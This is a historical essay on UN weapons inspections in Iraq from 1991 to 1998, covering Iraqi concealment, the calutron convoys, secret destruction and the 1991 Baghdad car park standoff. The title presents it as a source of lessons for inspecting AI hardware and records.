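# UNSCOM's surprise inspections and Iraq's concealment of weapons programmes, 1991–1998, with their lessons for inspecting AI hardware and records

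## The rules for inspecting Iraq after the 1991 war

Between 1991 and 1998, United Nations inspectors searched Iraq for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and for long-range missiles. They had the right to enter any site in the country without warning. The Iraqi government formally accepted that right, then spent much of the next eight years moving, hiding or destroying what the inspectors were looking for. The inspectors left in December 1998, hours before American and British air strikes, with many of their questions unanswered. Few other cases show in such detail how surprise inspections work against a government determined to defeat them, so the episode is of some interest to anyone who wants to inspect AI chips and the records of their use.

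Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. The UN Security Council cut off nearly all Iraqi trade, and a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out in early 1991. Iraq had used chemical weapons in its war with Iran during the 1980s and against its own villages. A single attack on Halabja in March 1988 killed an estimated 5,000 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq*, a chronology of the inspections. Some governments also suspected that Iraq had a nuclear weapons programme. The Council therefore made disarmament a condition of the permanent ceasefire.

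### Declare, verify, destroy

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)*, adopted on 3 April, required Iraq to give up all chemical and biological weapons, all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres and anything that could be used to make a nuclear weapon, along with the laboratories and factories behind them. It also created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to inspect the chemical, biological and missile programmes. UNSCOM's *Disarmament* (1999), a report written in the weeks after the inspectors withdrew, describes a three-step system in which Iraq discloses everything, the Commission verifies the disclosure, and the banned items are then subject to destruction, removal or "rendering harmless" under international supervision.

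The drafters expected the process to go quickly. Iraq had 15 days to declare what it held. The UN Secretary-General had 45 days to write a plan for the inspections, and the work was to take 45 days from the Council's approval of that plan. By 17 June the Council had to pass another resolution, *Resolution 699 (1991)*, to confirm that the inspectors could continue past that deadline, which they did for seven and a half years.

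Iraq's declaration was its own written account of the types, amounts and locations of its banned weapons, materials and facilities. The first one arrived on 18 April. According to UNSCOM's chronology of events, Iraq declared some chemical weapons and 53 missiles, and denied having any biological weapons programme. A revised version came within a month, and many more followed. Tucker (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*, drew on his own time as an UNSCOM inspector to argue that even misleading declarations were useful, because inspectors could check them for internal consistency and against outside evidence, and the discrepancies gave them leads.

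The basic tool for that check is the material balance. Inspectors add up what a country made or imported, subtract what it used, destroyed or handed over, and compare the result with what they can find. In one case that Tucker describes, foreign suppliers told UNSCOM that in 1988 alone Iraq had imported nearly 39 tons of growth medium, the nutrient used to culture bacteria. UNSCOM could account for only 22 tons. The material balance doesn't show whether someone hid the missing 17 tons or so, used them to grow bacteria, or simply kept poor records.

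A balance is also unreliable if its starting total is wrong. UNSCOM conceded that many of its balances started from totals that Iraq had declared and UNSCOM had not always verified. In July 1998 inspectors found an Iraqi document on the use of chemical weapons in the 1980s that put the number of aerial bombs used about 6,000 below the declared figure. If the document was right, up to 6,000 bombs that inspectors had not been looking for could have been left over in 1991. UNSCOM drew up no balance for biological weapons because it had no firm figures for either side of the calculation.

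Iraq and UNSCOM disagreed about who had the burden of proof. In August 1998 Iraq argued that UNSCOM must either show that Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM replied that the Council had put the duty of full disclosure on Iraq, and that reversing the burden would risk serious error because Iraq controlled access to the most important information. UNSCOM's reading of the resolution seems right to me, but under that rule a government that had destroyed its weapons and kept no records would fail the test just as one with a hidden stockpile would.

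The Council used trade bans to press Iraq to disarm. Under Resolution 687, the ban on buying Iraqi goods, mainly oil, would lapse once the Council agreed that Iraq had completed every disarmament step. The Council would review the ban on selling to Iraq, which exempted food and medicine, every sixty days in light of Iraq's conduct. Iraq would therefore get the larger reward, the end of the ban on its exports, only after it had fully disarmed, and any permanent member of the Council could withhold it. In 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said that Washington opposed lifting sanctions automatically once Iraq had disarmed. The Arms Control Association judges that this position in effect removed Iraq's only incentive to cooperate.

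### What the inspectors could do

Resolution 687 contains little about the inspectors' powers beyond a right to "urgent, on-site inspection". UN officials wrote the details and sent them to Baghdad on 6 May 1991. As Tucker tells it, Iraq first rejected them as an infringement of its sovereignty and gave way under heavy pressure from the Council, including an implicit threat of renewed military action. In the letters that the United Nations and Iraq exchanged that month, the inspectors gained the right to:

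- move around Iraq "without advance notice", with their own vehicles and equipment;
- enter any site, above or below ground, whether or not Iraq had declared it, and inspect any number of sites at once;
- request and copy any record, and keep or remove any relevant item;
- take photographs from the ground or the air, interview people, and send samples abroad for analysis;
- install monitoring equipment and use their own radio and satellite links.

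The letters also required the inspectorates to tell Iraq when an inspection was starting, which site it concerned and who was leading the team. They did not specify how long before the team's arrival this notice had to be given, so the inspectors could choose how much surprise to use.

The Council went further that summer, after Iraq tried in June to keep a convoy of uranium-enrichment equipment from inspectors. In *Security Council resolution 707 (1991)*, of 15 August, it condemned Iraq's violations and demanded a "full, final and complete disclosure" of all the banned programmes, along with immediate, unconditional and unrestricted access to sites, equipment and records. Three weeks later, Iraq blocked the first team that planned to use helicopters. According to UNSCOM's chronology, the Council's president repeated on 24 September that the Commission alone could decide which documents,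 sites and materials were open to inspection.

In Resolution 715, adopted in October, the UN Security Council approved plans for long-term monitoring of Iraqi industry after disarmament. It also confirmed that UNSCOM could designate further places for inspection and overflight, and asked for a system to track other countries' sales of relevant goods to Iraq. The resolution set no end date. At the Council's meeting on the resolution, one speaker attacked the plan as "a new type of occupation". Iraq refused to accept the resolution until November 1993.

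Although these powers look complete on paper, UNMOVIC, the commission that later replaced UNSCOM, thought that Resolution 687 lacked specifics and that its language about Iraqi sovereignty gave at least the impression of limits. Iraq did obtain special entry procedures for some sites in 1996 and 1998.

### Two inspectorates and borrowed intelligence

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that checks civil nuclear programmes, took charge of the nuclear inspections. David Kay, an American IAEA official who led some of the early ones, explained his view of how this happened in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with David Kay* (2000). He said that the first draft of Resolution 687 gave the IAEA no role, and that France insisted on one. In his account, the compromise gave the job to the agency's Director-General, Hans Blix, rather than its board of governors,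 where Iraq almost always had a seat. Blix set up a small unit, the IAEA Action Team, under the Italian Maurizio Zifferero.

The two bodies depended on each other. Only UNSCOM could designate undeclared sites, including nuclear ones, so Kay carried papers signed by Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired the Commission. The IAEA had specialists in nuclear material but very few people who had worked on a weapons programme, and UNSCOM recruited people with that experience from national governments. Tucker describes the collaboration as tense and sometimes openly hostile, and would have given UNSCOM the lead on everything. Kay blamed some of the trouble on personal animosity between Ekeus and Blix, who was also Swedish. He and a colleague once asked them to stop speaking Swedish to each other because they quarrelled less harshly in English.

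Both inspectorates relied on governments to tell them where to look. UNSCOM sent Iraq's declarations to about 60 member states for comment, and some replied with details of suspect facilities that Iraq had left out. A few also shared satellite photographs, but only with the chairman's office and chief inspectors, and UNSCOM staff could not keep them for analysis. In September 1991 the United States began flying a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft, for UNSCOM, which chose the locations to photograph and kept the film. By 1996, Tucker reports, UNSCOM's own analysts were choosing most of the sites for surprise inspections.

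Kay warned against overrating the intelligence. He told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that much of what the agencies thought they knew was "simply wrong" and that inspectors on the ground corrected it. To do this, inspectors had to report back to the agencies. Kay did so on Ekeus's instructions, because he wanted better information for his next trip. He also admitted that the growing dependence on the agencies troubled him. It left the inspectors open to accusations of spying, and by 1999 there were news reports that the United States had used UNSCOM to collect intelligence for its own purposes.

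### Notice, warning time and clearing time

In a no-notice inspection, the inspected side learns the site only when the team arrives or is already on its way. The inspectors in 1991 were not used to working this way. IAEA inspections were typically announced, and Blix told his teams to give Iraq at least 24 hours' notice of each site, and 48 if possible. When Kay later stopped giving notice, IAEA colleagues told him he had endangered their lives, since other countries might now suspect them of planning surprise inspections too. He believed he would have lost his job if he had found nothing.

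American inspectors who had worked under the arms treaties with the Soviet Union objected too. Kay recalled nine years later that those treaties had no unannounced visits at the time. Negotiators settled the hard questions in advance, down to whether inspectors could measure a vehicle with a yardstick or a tape measure. They assumed that a state that signed would either comply or cheat somewhere outside the agreed procedures.

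Advance notice does little harm when inspectors are counting material that a state has already declared, because a shortfall will usually still be there two days later. Notice matters far more when they are looking for something the state denies having. The outcome then depends largely on warning time and clearing time. *Warning time* is the time between the inspected side learning the destination and inspectors controlling the exits. *Clearing time* is how long the inspected side needs to remove, hide or destroy what the inspectors seek. A surprise inspection can find an object only if clearing time exceeds warning time, or if clearing leaves traces.

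Suppose a crew needs eight hours to load a set of machines and drive them away. With 24 hours' notice it can remove them all before inspectors arrive, but with three hours' notice the machines will still be on the site, perhaps half loaded. The inspectors must also be at the right place and recognise what they see, so notice shorter than the clearing time is necessary but far from sufficient. Clearing time varies enormously with the object. Paper burns in minutes, whereas some of the electromagnets in Iraq's enrichment programme were 4.5 metres across and needed heavy transporters.

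Warning time is often longer than the official notice. It starts early if the host overhears the plan, and it continues while guards hold a team at the front gate and items can leave through the back. Tucker describes how inspectors tried to shorten it by taking roundabout routes, ordering workers to stay on the site until the search was over, and watching the perimeter from helicopters. But flying teams to distant sites by helicopter added a delay, because Iraq insisted on 15 hours' notice to stand down its air defences. Inspectors responded by naming a large block of airspace, which hid the exact target but still revealed the region.

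Short notice can help inspectors even when the object has gone, because traces may remain. Tucker argues that a violator who has to rush a clean-up is more likely to make mistakes and leave evidence behind. After about a week of announced visits in June 1991, Kay had concluded that if he told the Iraqis a day ahead where he was going, they would move the material or, failing that, find some reason to keep him out.

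## April to July 1991: the convoy of uranium-enrichment equipment and the secret destruction

Iraq had been preparing for the inspectors since April, weeks before the first arrived. The clearest evidence is an internal report from al-Atheer, the plant where Iraqi engineers were working on a nuclear weapon. Iraq handed it over to UNSCOM in August 1995 in a large cache of papers, and UNSCOM summarised it in an appendix on Iraqi obstruction that the United Nations published in 1999. According to the report, a "high-level committee" ordered the plant in April 1991 to remove evidence of its real work, send its documents to hiding places, alter the buildings, make up cover stories and hold mock inspections. The report also describes how the plant carried out these orders.

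UNSCOM's descriptions of the paper differ on its date. According to the appendix, its title gives the period covered as 1 June 1990 to 7 June 1991, so it can't have been finished before June. But in a June 1998 briefing to the Security Council, reproduced in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* (2008), UNSCOM dated it 4 April 1991. That may be the date of the orders, one day after the Council adopted Resolution 687.

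UNSCOM inferred the wider policy from Iraq's false declarations and other evidence. In spring 1991 Saddam Hussein's office collected reports on the weapons that the armed forces still had. A committee that included Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, then decided to give the inspectors only some of them, mostly the least modern. According to *Deception Activities*, a Federation of American Scientists account that draws on UNSCOM papers, Iraq declared 48 operational missiles and kept 85. It declared 38,000 chemical munitions, empty or filled, and kept 46,000. It kept all its biological weapons and declared none.

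Iraq at first declared nothing nuclear either. According to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), Zifferero wrote to Baghdad on 19 April, the day after Iraq's declaration, to ask for clarification. On 27 April Iraq sent a list of nuclear materials and facilities, mainly at Tuwaitha, its nuclear research centre near Baghdad, but did not mention any uranium-enrichment programme.

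### Buried objects at Tuwaitha

In mid-May the IAEA sent 34 people to check the list, led by Dimitri Perricos, Kay's fellow deputy on the Action Team. They found a site that bombing had wrecked and Iraqi crews had then cleared. In its report on the first two inspections, *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991), the agency noted that nearly all the records had gone. Building 80, which Iraq described as a physics laboratory, had a 7.4-megawatt power supply, far too large for that purpose, and the Iraqis had even removed a very strong reinforced-concrete floor. After the team left, the Iraqis levelled what remained of building 80 and of building 85, a chemistry block.

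The inspectors had also missed material buried outside the fence at Tuwaitha. Kay told the Yale-UN Oral History Project that satellite photographs taken just before the visit showed the Iraqis burying a large amount of it. American analysts took this for a clean-up after the bombing and didn't mention it to the team. As the inspectors were leaving, one analyst noticed that the Iraqis were digging the objects up again. By luck, he had studied another bombed site in January that nobody had identified as nuclear, and he remembered seeing the same odd shapes there, though nobody knew what they were.

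Iraq had about six weeks between Resolution 687 and this first inspection, which was plenty of time to hide heavy equipment. The equipment would stay hidden if the inspectors did not search the right place during their week-long visit.

### Four days at Abu Ghraib

The IAEA quickly put together a second team to confront Iraq, led by Zifferero, with Kay as his deputy. Kay wanted to show Iraqi officials the satellite photographs, as the American ambassador Adlai Stevenson had done at the Security Council during the Cuban missile crisis. The US government refused because it considered such images among its most valuable secrets. Kay understood, though not at first hand, that President George H. W. Bush had made the decision himself. Without the pictures, the team could only ask Iraqi officials about objects they denied having.

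The team met Iraq's foreign minister late on 22 June. American analysts had traced some of the objects to a military area at Abu Ghraib, west of Baghdad, and the inspectors told the Iraqis that night where they wanted to go, as Blix's rule on notice required. The next morning their escorts drove them to the wrong place. When the inspectors objected, the escorts replied that they knew their own country. The team then used a GPS receiver, a device few people had seen in 1991, to show them where they were. The escorts still refused to take the team to the site, saying that senior officials lived there. The Iraqis also turned the team away from a neighbouring camp and another across the road, because the inspectors had not asked to visit them in advance.

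From the last of these gates the inspectors could hear the equipment moving. Kay and two others drove round the perimeter, climbed on to the roof of their Land Rover and photographed the objects over a fence and some bamboo. They then talked their way into the base next door and took more photographs from a rooftop until security men made them leave about ten minutes later. Kay's memory is the only source for the bamboo and the rooftop, but the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Fifth Meeting* (1991) supports the outline of the account. It records that at an emergency meeting on 26 June the Austrian and Belgian delegates both referred to equipment that the team had already seen at the site.

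According to the IAEA's dates, Iraq refused entry on 23 and 25 June and let the team in on 26 June. By then the equipment had gone. The American delegate told the Council that the inspectors had at one point had to step aside to let heavy moving equipment into the site. The French delegate complained that "four days were lost", during which Iraq could have removed any traces as well.

Iraq's ambassador, al-Anbari, answered that there had been a delay of one day for practical reasons. Bombing had destroyed Iraq's communications, the base was far from central Baghdad, and the visit fell during the Feast of the Sacrifice, a major Muslim holiday. He also argued that a government with something to hide would not have waited more than eighty days after the resolution before moving it. The British delegate had already remarked that the holiday did not seem to have slowed the Iraqis clearing the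 site. In 1995 UNSCOM read in the al-Atheer report that the hiding had begun in April 1991, which contradicted al-Anbari's argument about the eighty days.

### "Toward" the base

Blix recalled Zifferero and some of the team and told Kay to keep pressing. The IAEA's report lists 18 people from eight countries, with Kay as chief inspector from 26 June, but Kay remembered a team of eleven, five or six of whom stayed with him. The report also lists visits to Zaafaraniya on 26 June and al-Musayyib on 27 June, which Kay's account omits.

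American satellites had meanwhile found the objects again. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Inspectors' Work, Ties to U.S. Shrouded in Mystery* (1992), which drew on an interview with Kay, described cranes lifting dozens of giant discs on to tank transporters, which carried them to another camp six miles away, near Falluja. Within hours Washington sent Kay a coded message through the inspectors' base in Bahrain. Kay later said the camp was much closer, about two and a half kilometres beyond the places where the team had spent the week.

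On the evening of 27 June by the IAEA's dates, the day before the visit, the inspectors talked while walking beside noisy roads because they believed that the Iraqis had bugged their hotel rooms. Some wanted an unannounced inspection at once and others wanted to give up. Kay proposed something in between. When the escorts asked where the team was going the next day, he said "toward" the base it had visited before. The new camp lay further along the same road, and Kay was counting on the escorts to miss the difference between "toward" and "to" because prepositions are hard in a foreign language.

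In the morning Kay rode in a Land Rover, which was harder to bug than the team's bus. At the last police roadblock his driver, a New Zealander, pulled out in front of the Iraqi security cars. They sounded their horns, overtook him and forced him to stop. Kay told them that the destination was a little further on and agreed to follow them. The camp was three or four kilometres away, and he expected the escorts to miss it because they did not know where to stop. They drove past, and Kay nearly missed the camp too, because he had not seen the photographs and his coded directions had the landmarks on the wrong side of the highway. About 300 metres past the gate his driver swung across the grass between the lanes and turned back. The Land Rover reached the gate with no Iraqi security men behind it, but the other inspectors were still on the bus.

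The escorts soon caught up. The base commander came to the gate and told Kay he could not let anyone in without permission. Kay set up a satellite telephone and threatened to call the Security Council. The commander still refused, but he insisted he had nothing on his base and offered to let the inspectors look from a water tower inside the fence. Three of them climbed up with video cameras and binoculars. Ninety seconds after they began recording, large clouds of dust appeared at the back of the camp, where vehicles were leaving.

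American analysts had assured Kay that all three entrances were at the front, where a few people could watch them, but they had missed a small emergency exit at the back. Kay sent three inspectors round the outside, and they photographed the discs at close range on a convoy of more than 85 vehicles. Iraqi soldiers opened fire. Kay telephoned Ekeus and not Blix, because Ekeus reported to the Security Council, which Kay thought was the only body that could protect his team. Kay later heard that the regime had shot the base commander the next day, and that the security services had never told the man what they had put on his base.

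Kay gave this account nine years afterwards, but documents from 1991 support its main events. The UN Security Council met that same evening, and its *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Nine Hundred and Ninety-Sixth Meeting* (1991) records the president's report that Iraq had refused entry and ignored the acting chief inspector's request that nothing be moved. He also reported that Iraqi soldiers had fired into the air while inspectors tried to photograph loaded vehicles leaving. *U.N. to Send Special Mission to Baghdad* (1991), from the Wireless File, a US government news service, adds Ekeus's account that the trucks had left by the southern end of the camp and that the Iraqis had tried to seize the cameras. The word "toward", the U-turn, the water tower, the ninety seconds and the figure of 85 vehicles come only from Kay. The Los Angeles Times reported that the team forced its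 way into the camp, which contradicts both the IAEA and Ekeus.

| Date | Site | Warning Iraq had | What happened to the equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Tuwaitha | About six weeks | Crews had buried it nearby, and dug it up as the team left |
| 23 June | Abu Ghraib | One night | Iraq kept the team out while crews moved it |
| 26 June | Abu Ghraib | More than three days | It had gone when Iraq let the team in |
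| 28 June | Falluja | Minutes | It left by the back on trucks, and inspectors photographed it |

These dates put rough limits on how long it took to clear each site. Clearing Abu Ghraib took more than one night, because crews were still at work when the team arrived on 23 June, and less than three and a half days. At Falluja the discs were already on trucks, so clearing the camp took only as long as driving out of it. A United Nations photo caption identifies the site as the Fallujah Military Transport Command, where equipment could easily be kept loaded on trucks. Kay counted his ninety seconds from the start of the video and did not mention how long he had argued at the gate before that, so the whole interval could have been ten minutes or half an hour.

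Kay's trick cut Iraq's notice from a night to a few minutes. The trucks still got away because the inspectors never controlled the back exit, but Iraq no longer had time to send them off unseen. If one vehicle had left every twenty seconds, for example, 85 vehicles would have taken nearly half an hour to leave, long enough for three people to drive round a military camp and take pictures.

### Why the magnets pointed to a bomb

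The discs were parts of calutrons, machines that separate the two main isotopes of uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A calutron turns a uranium compound into a beam of charged atoms, or ions, and sends it through a strong magnetic field inside a vacuum chamber. The field bends the beam into a curve of radius

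$$r = \frac{1}{B}\sqrt{\frac{2mV}{q}}$$

where $m$ is the mass of an ion, $q$ its charge, $V$ the accelerating voltage and $B$ the strength of the field. The heavier ions follow a slightly wider curve, and pockets in the right places catch the two isotopes separately. The ratio of the two radii is the square root of 238/235, or about 1.006. The larger machines described in the IAEA's *Rapport sur la quatrième inspection effectuée en Iraq par l'AIEA* (1991) had a beam radius of 1,200 millimetres. After half a turn in such a machine, the two isotopes are only about 15 millimetres apart. A wider curve gives a wider gap, which is one reason why the magnets are so large. Those on the trucks weighed 40 tons each, according to the Los Angeles Times.

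Calutrons use a lot of electricity and labour for the uranium they produce, so they are a poor way to supply power stations. But the United States used them to make the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, as the physicist Gsponer (2001) pointed out in *Iraq's calutrons*, and the IAEA noted that most nuclear-armed states had used the method for their first highly enriched uranium. The method also suited a country working in secret because the design was in the open literature and much of the equipment was easy to buy. Kay later learned from Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the scientist who ran Iraq's programme, that Iraq had also expected nobody to look for such an outdated method.

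The inspectors also found evidence in the buildings. Iraqi crews had removed the machines, but could not easily remove the wiring and plumbing. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, the inspectors found a hall with a power supply of more than 100 megawatts, cooled and purified water, and platforms with room for about a hundred separators. At al-Hamath, next to Tuwaitha, a military escort told them that the buildings were for maintaining trucks, but the Iraqis later said they were a machine shop. Crews had stripped both buildings and taken up parts of the concrete floor. They had left two travelling cranes. One was strongly magnetised, and one still bore the name of the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission. The alterations and cover stories at both places were of the kind that the committee had ordered at al-Atheer.

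Kay recalled that nobody questioned that Iraq had a weapons programme once his team had found the calutrons, but the Iraqis did. In August Jaffar repeatedly denied any military purpose, while admitting that the equipment could obviously serve one. Kay also told his interviewer that highly enriched uranium has only one purpose, but Iraq's own research reactor ran on it. The scale of the plant is better evidence of a weapons programme. Iraq planned 90 separators for Tarmiya, running 55% of the time. The IAEA had estimated that one separator might make a gram of highly enriched uranium a day, which would give the plant under 20 kilograms a year. It seems unlikely that a country would spend billions of dollars on that to fuel a research reactor. But the IAEA team that returned in late July, again under Kay, could not establish that Iraq had been working on the weapon itself. The inspectors found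 documents about that work in September.

### The committee of 30 June

On the evening of the shooting, the Security Council decided to send Ekeus, Blix and Yasushi Akashi, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, to Baghdad, and they arrived on 30 June. The UN secretary-general, Pérez de Cuéllar (1991), sent their report to the Council in *Lettre datée du 4 juillet 1991*. Iraqi ministers promised inspectors free access, including the right to stop and search moving vehicles, and complained that the inspectors had given too little notice in June. The three officials replied that they would always give appropriate notice, but that for movable objects this could mean very little or none.

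Iraq did not keep its promises over the next few days. On 1 and 2 July it showed inspectors some equipment at Falluja, but not the objects they had seen on 28 June. Officials said that the atomic energy commission had passed equipment to the army, which was to destroy anything that might violate the resolution. They took Blix and the team to see some of the remains, and the main pieces were related to research. The head of the atomic energy commission told the visitors categorically that Iraq had never had a programme to enrich uranium.

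Within a week Iraq reversed itself, and on 7 July it declared a large secret enrichment programme based mainly on calutrons, with less work on gas centrifuges and other methods, and some laboratory work on separating plutonium. According to UNSCOM's briefing to the Council, Iraq admitted in 1996 that it had formed a committee under Tariq Aziz on 30 June, the day the UN delegation arrived, to deal with the weapons and material it had kept back. This committee decided that Iraq had to declare the nuclear programme. UNSCOM's papers also mention a "high-level committee" in April, and it isn't clear how many members the two committees shared.

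The declaration was incomplete. From 7 to 18 July a third IAEA team recovered calutron parts that the army had scattered and partly destroyed. Iraq gave that team little information about the centrifuges, and later admitted trying to deceive it on at least one point. The next team found a large, undamaged centrifuge factory that nobody outside Iraq had known to be nuclear. Iraq had moved the factory's machine tools elsewhere around 25 July, more than two weeks after its supposedly full declaration, and said it did so to protect them from air attack.

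### Secret destruction

The committee's second decision, which caused more trouble in the long run, was to destroy many of the weapons hidden since April and not tell the inspectors. UNSCOM called this unilateral destruction. By Iraq's account, most of it took place in July 1991. Because no inspectors supervised the work, Iraq broke Resolution 687 even where it did destroy the weapons.

Iraq probably destroyed the weapons in secret because, after Falluja, it feared that inspectors might find them, and because handing them over would have exposed its April declarations as false. Iraq later said that it had also wanted to hide its progress in making its own missiles. It did not admit the destruction until March 1992, and then only because UNSCOM had shown that it had evidence of weapons beyond those destroyed under supervision. In November 1997 Iraq wrote to the Security Council that the destruction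 was "carried out entirely unrecorded" because nobody had foreseen that Iraq would need to prove it.

UNSCOM at first found the account broadly consistent with Iraq's declarations about its programmes, but changed its mind as it tested the details. Iraq had scattered unrelated parts where it had destroyed missile warheads, so that inspectors would believe they had accounted for all the warheads, and it had melted down weapons and components so that nobody could count them. Until August 1997 Iraq maintained that it had destroyed its hidden missile launchers in July 1991. UNSCOM then checked satellite and aerial photographs from that July and found no sign of this, and Iraq changed the date to October.

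The most troubling discrepancy was at al-Alam, a dry riverbed north of Tikrit. Iraq told UNSCOM that in July 1991 it had sent ten trucks there with parts and tools from its programme to copy the Soviet Scud missile, and had blown up the contents. Photographs from 1 to 7 July showed more than a hundred vehicles, and Iraq never explained the other ninety or so. The vehicles stayed until 18 July, and UNSCOM saw no sign of destruction until 22 July, after they had dispersed. The photographs don't show what the vehicles carried, and some may have been escorts or had nothing to do with weapons. But they were there the week after the shooting at Falluja, when Iraq, by its own account, was gathering hidden material at collection points around the country. UNSCOM searched government and security offices around Tikrit and found no records of the convoy, but it learned that convoys under the Special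 Security Organization, the service that protected Saddam Hussein, could pass checkpoints without papers.

UNSCOM could prove that Iraq had diverted some of the material. In July 1991 Major Izzadine al-Majid, an officer of the Special Republican Guard, the elite troops who guarded the regime, was ordered to take in a shipment of production tools and missile-engine parts that should have gone to the secret destruction. He hid them at his villa in the Baghdad suburb of Abu Ghraib until March 1992, when the Guard collected them and took them somewhere else. That same month, Iraq told the UN that it had destroyed everything. Iraq had declared none of this, and UNSCOM learned it from al-Majid and others who had taken part. Iraq then replied that the material had come from al-Alam and that Hussein Kamal, the former head of its weapons industry, had ordered the deception. In July 1998 Iraq admitted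 that it had misled UNSCOM for the previous two years about the destruction of the engine parts.

The missing records did lasting damage to UNSCOM's material balance, which now had to subtract whatever Iraq had destroyed in secret. To estimate that amount, UNSCOM had little more than Iraq's word, some wreckage and the memories of witnesses whom Iraqi officials had often coached. If Iraq claimed to have blown up 85 missiles and inspectors dug up identifiable pieces of 80, for example, the other five might have shattered beyond recognition or might still be in storage. More digging could narrow the gap, but Iraq could close it only with records made at the time. The villa had already shown that items on the destroyed list could still be in storage.

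The lack of proof hurt Iraq more than the inspectors, since Iraq stayed under sanctions while the question remained open. American investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that it had destroyed most of its hidden weapons in 1991, but this came too late to help it. Iraq's frustration is plain in *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq* (Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi, 1998), which was given to members of the Security Council that June. The delegation argued that UNSCOM had accounted for all the missile engines and launchers and that this should settle the rest. UNSCOM also wanted the production records for ordinary missile warheads. Iraq maintained that these no longer existed and could offer only a table based on what the staff remembered. When UNSCOM asked for the diary of the missile fuel's destruction in 1991, the Iraqis replied that the fuel was made from common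 chemicals and did not matter much, and they did not produce a diary.

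## September 1991: the siege over nuclear documents in a Baghdad car park

By September 1991 the inspectors had photographs and pieces of Iraq's enrichment equipment, but no proof that anyone in Iraq had been designing a bomb. Their best evidence was a conversation during the mission that began in July, which Kay described to the Yale-UN Oral History Project. Jaffar had called the inspectors to his office late one night. As they were about to leave, he remarked that Iraq could have built a nuclear weapon if it had wanted to, and explained in technical detail how. Kay thought that some of the detail could only have come from someone who had done the work. He attributed the slip to pride, because Jaffar had given up a promising career in Western physics for a secret programme and wanted the visitors to know how good he was. But the remark was easy to deny, and Iraq continued to deny that it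 had a weapons programme.

Written records would be harder to explain away, and Iraq had already burned some. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, reports that the first team saw traces of burned papers inside and outside the wrecked buildings at Tuwaitha. The records the engineers still needed had to be somewhere else.

### Two buildings in central Baghdad

In July a defector reported that Iraq was gathering its nuclear documents together, and roughly where. Kay described what followed in an interview for *Spying on Saddam*, a 1999 documentary by the American television series Frontline. The suspect building was close to the hotel his team used in July and August. He wasn't ready to inspect it, but he went jogging every morning, and he ran round the building to see how Iraq guarded it. The Iraqi security men considered jogging a silly American habit, and they found him hard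 to follow when he ran the wrong way down one-way streets. By early September he and his colleagues were sure they had the right place.

The sixth IAEA inspection began on 22 September, two days after the fifth finished. Kay led 44 people, 27 of them Americans by Iraq's count. The team had two targets in central Baghdad and entered the first on 23 September.

The fullest description of how the inspectors got in is Iraq's *Carta de fecha 2 de octubre de 1991 dirigida al Secretario General* (1991), in which the foreign minister, Ahmed Hussein, complained that on both 23 and 24 September the team started two hours early, before the staff had come to work. He said that on the first day some inspectors climbed the walls before the vehicle carrying their Iraqi escort had arrived. He also said they broke down doors or forced the locks, and searched briefcases, letters and the pockets of laboratory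 coats. The minister wanted the inspectors to look bad, so the details may be exaggerated. But the early start fits Kay's recollection that the team was inside before the Iraqis realised what it had found, and Iraq had little reason to invent a story that made its security look poor.

The inspectors found papers on the weapons programme that day, but Iraqi officials seized them all after a five-hour standoff, according to a *Washington Times* report summarised in *Iraqi Nuclear Abstracts*, a collection of press summaries from the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (CNS). The seizure clearly breached the inspectors' rights under the May letters. The same day, the president of the Security Council told the press that Iraq had still not unconditionally accepted Resolution 707, adopted in August.

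### Four days in the car park

On 24 September the team went to the second building, again early. According to Thorne, this was the headquarters of the weapons programme, known as Petrochemical 3. The inspectors collected another set of documents. Kay recalled that Iraqi officials then forced them out of the building and told them they could leave the car park, but not with the papers. The inspectors refused to hand over this second set and said they would stay as long as the papers did.

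The inspectors lived in and around their bus until 28 September. They ate American military rations, and Kay kept them busy writing reports they would have had to write anyway. Iraqi officials called them "guests of the state". Families in the flats overlooking the car park could watch them, and the foreign minister later complained that an inspector had undressed in full view on the pretext of washing.

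Kay thought that an attempt to rescue the team by force would have been a disaster, because the car park was in the middle of the capital and surrounded by tall buildings. He tried instead to make the situation more uncomfortable for the Iraqis than for the inspectors, using a satellite telephone. On his first mission the telephone had filled two huge suitcases, but by September it fitted into a briefcase. Ekeus asked the inspectors whether they would talk to the press, and they agreed, so reporters rang the car park from all over the world. Kay told Frontline that the calls followed the morning, noon and evening news from Japan and Australia round to the United States.

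The telephone was useful only as long as Iraq let it work. Kay later learned that Iraqi officials had considered disabling it, but decided not to because they couldn't tell how other governments would react if the team suddenly lost contact. The regular calls therefore protected the line as well as the team, since everyone would have noticed an interruption. The Iraqis also had to consider that the coalition that had defeated them seven months earlier might attack, and Kay kept reminding them that they could not predict what it would do. On 26 September Iraq complained to the UN Secretary-General that American aircraft had entered its airspace on the two previous days. The complaint does not connect the flights with the siege, but they must have added to Iraq's worry.

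Kay credited the Security Council rather than the telephone. When he briefed its members in private afterwards, the first two states to support the team's actions were Cuba and Yemen, neither of which had voted for Resolution 687. The Soviet Union was in no position to shield Iraq. In August Saddam Hussein had congratulated the leaders of the failed coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, and Kay noticed that the Soviets became more helpful after that. His view is plausible, because publicity puts pressure on a government mainly through what other governments may do, and in September 1991 no Council member was willing to take Iraq's side. Kay believed that this unity was breaking up by 1994, and that this made aggressive inspections much more hazardous.

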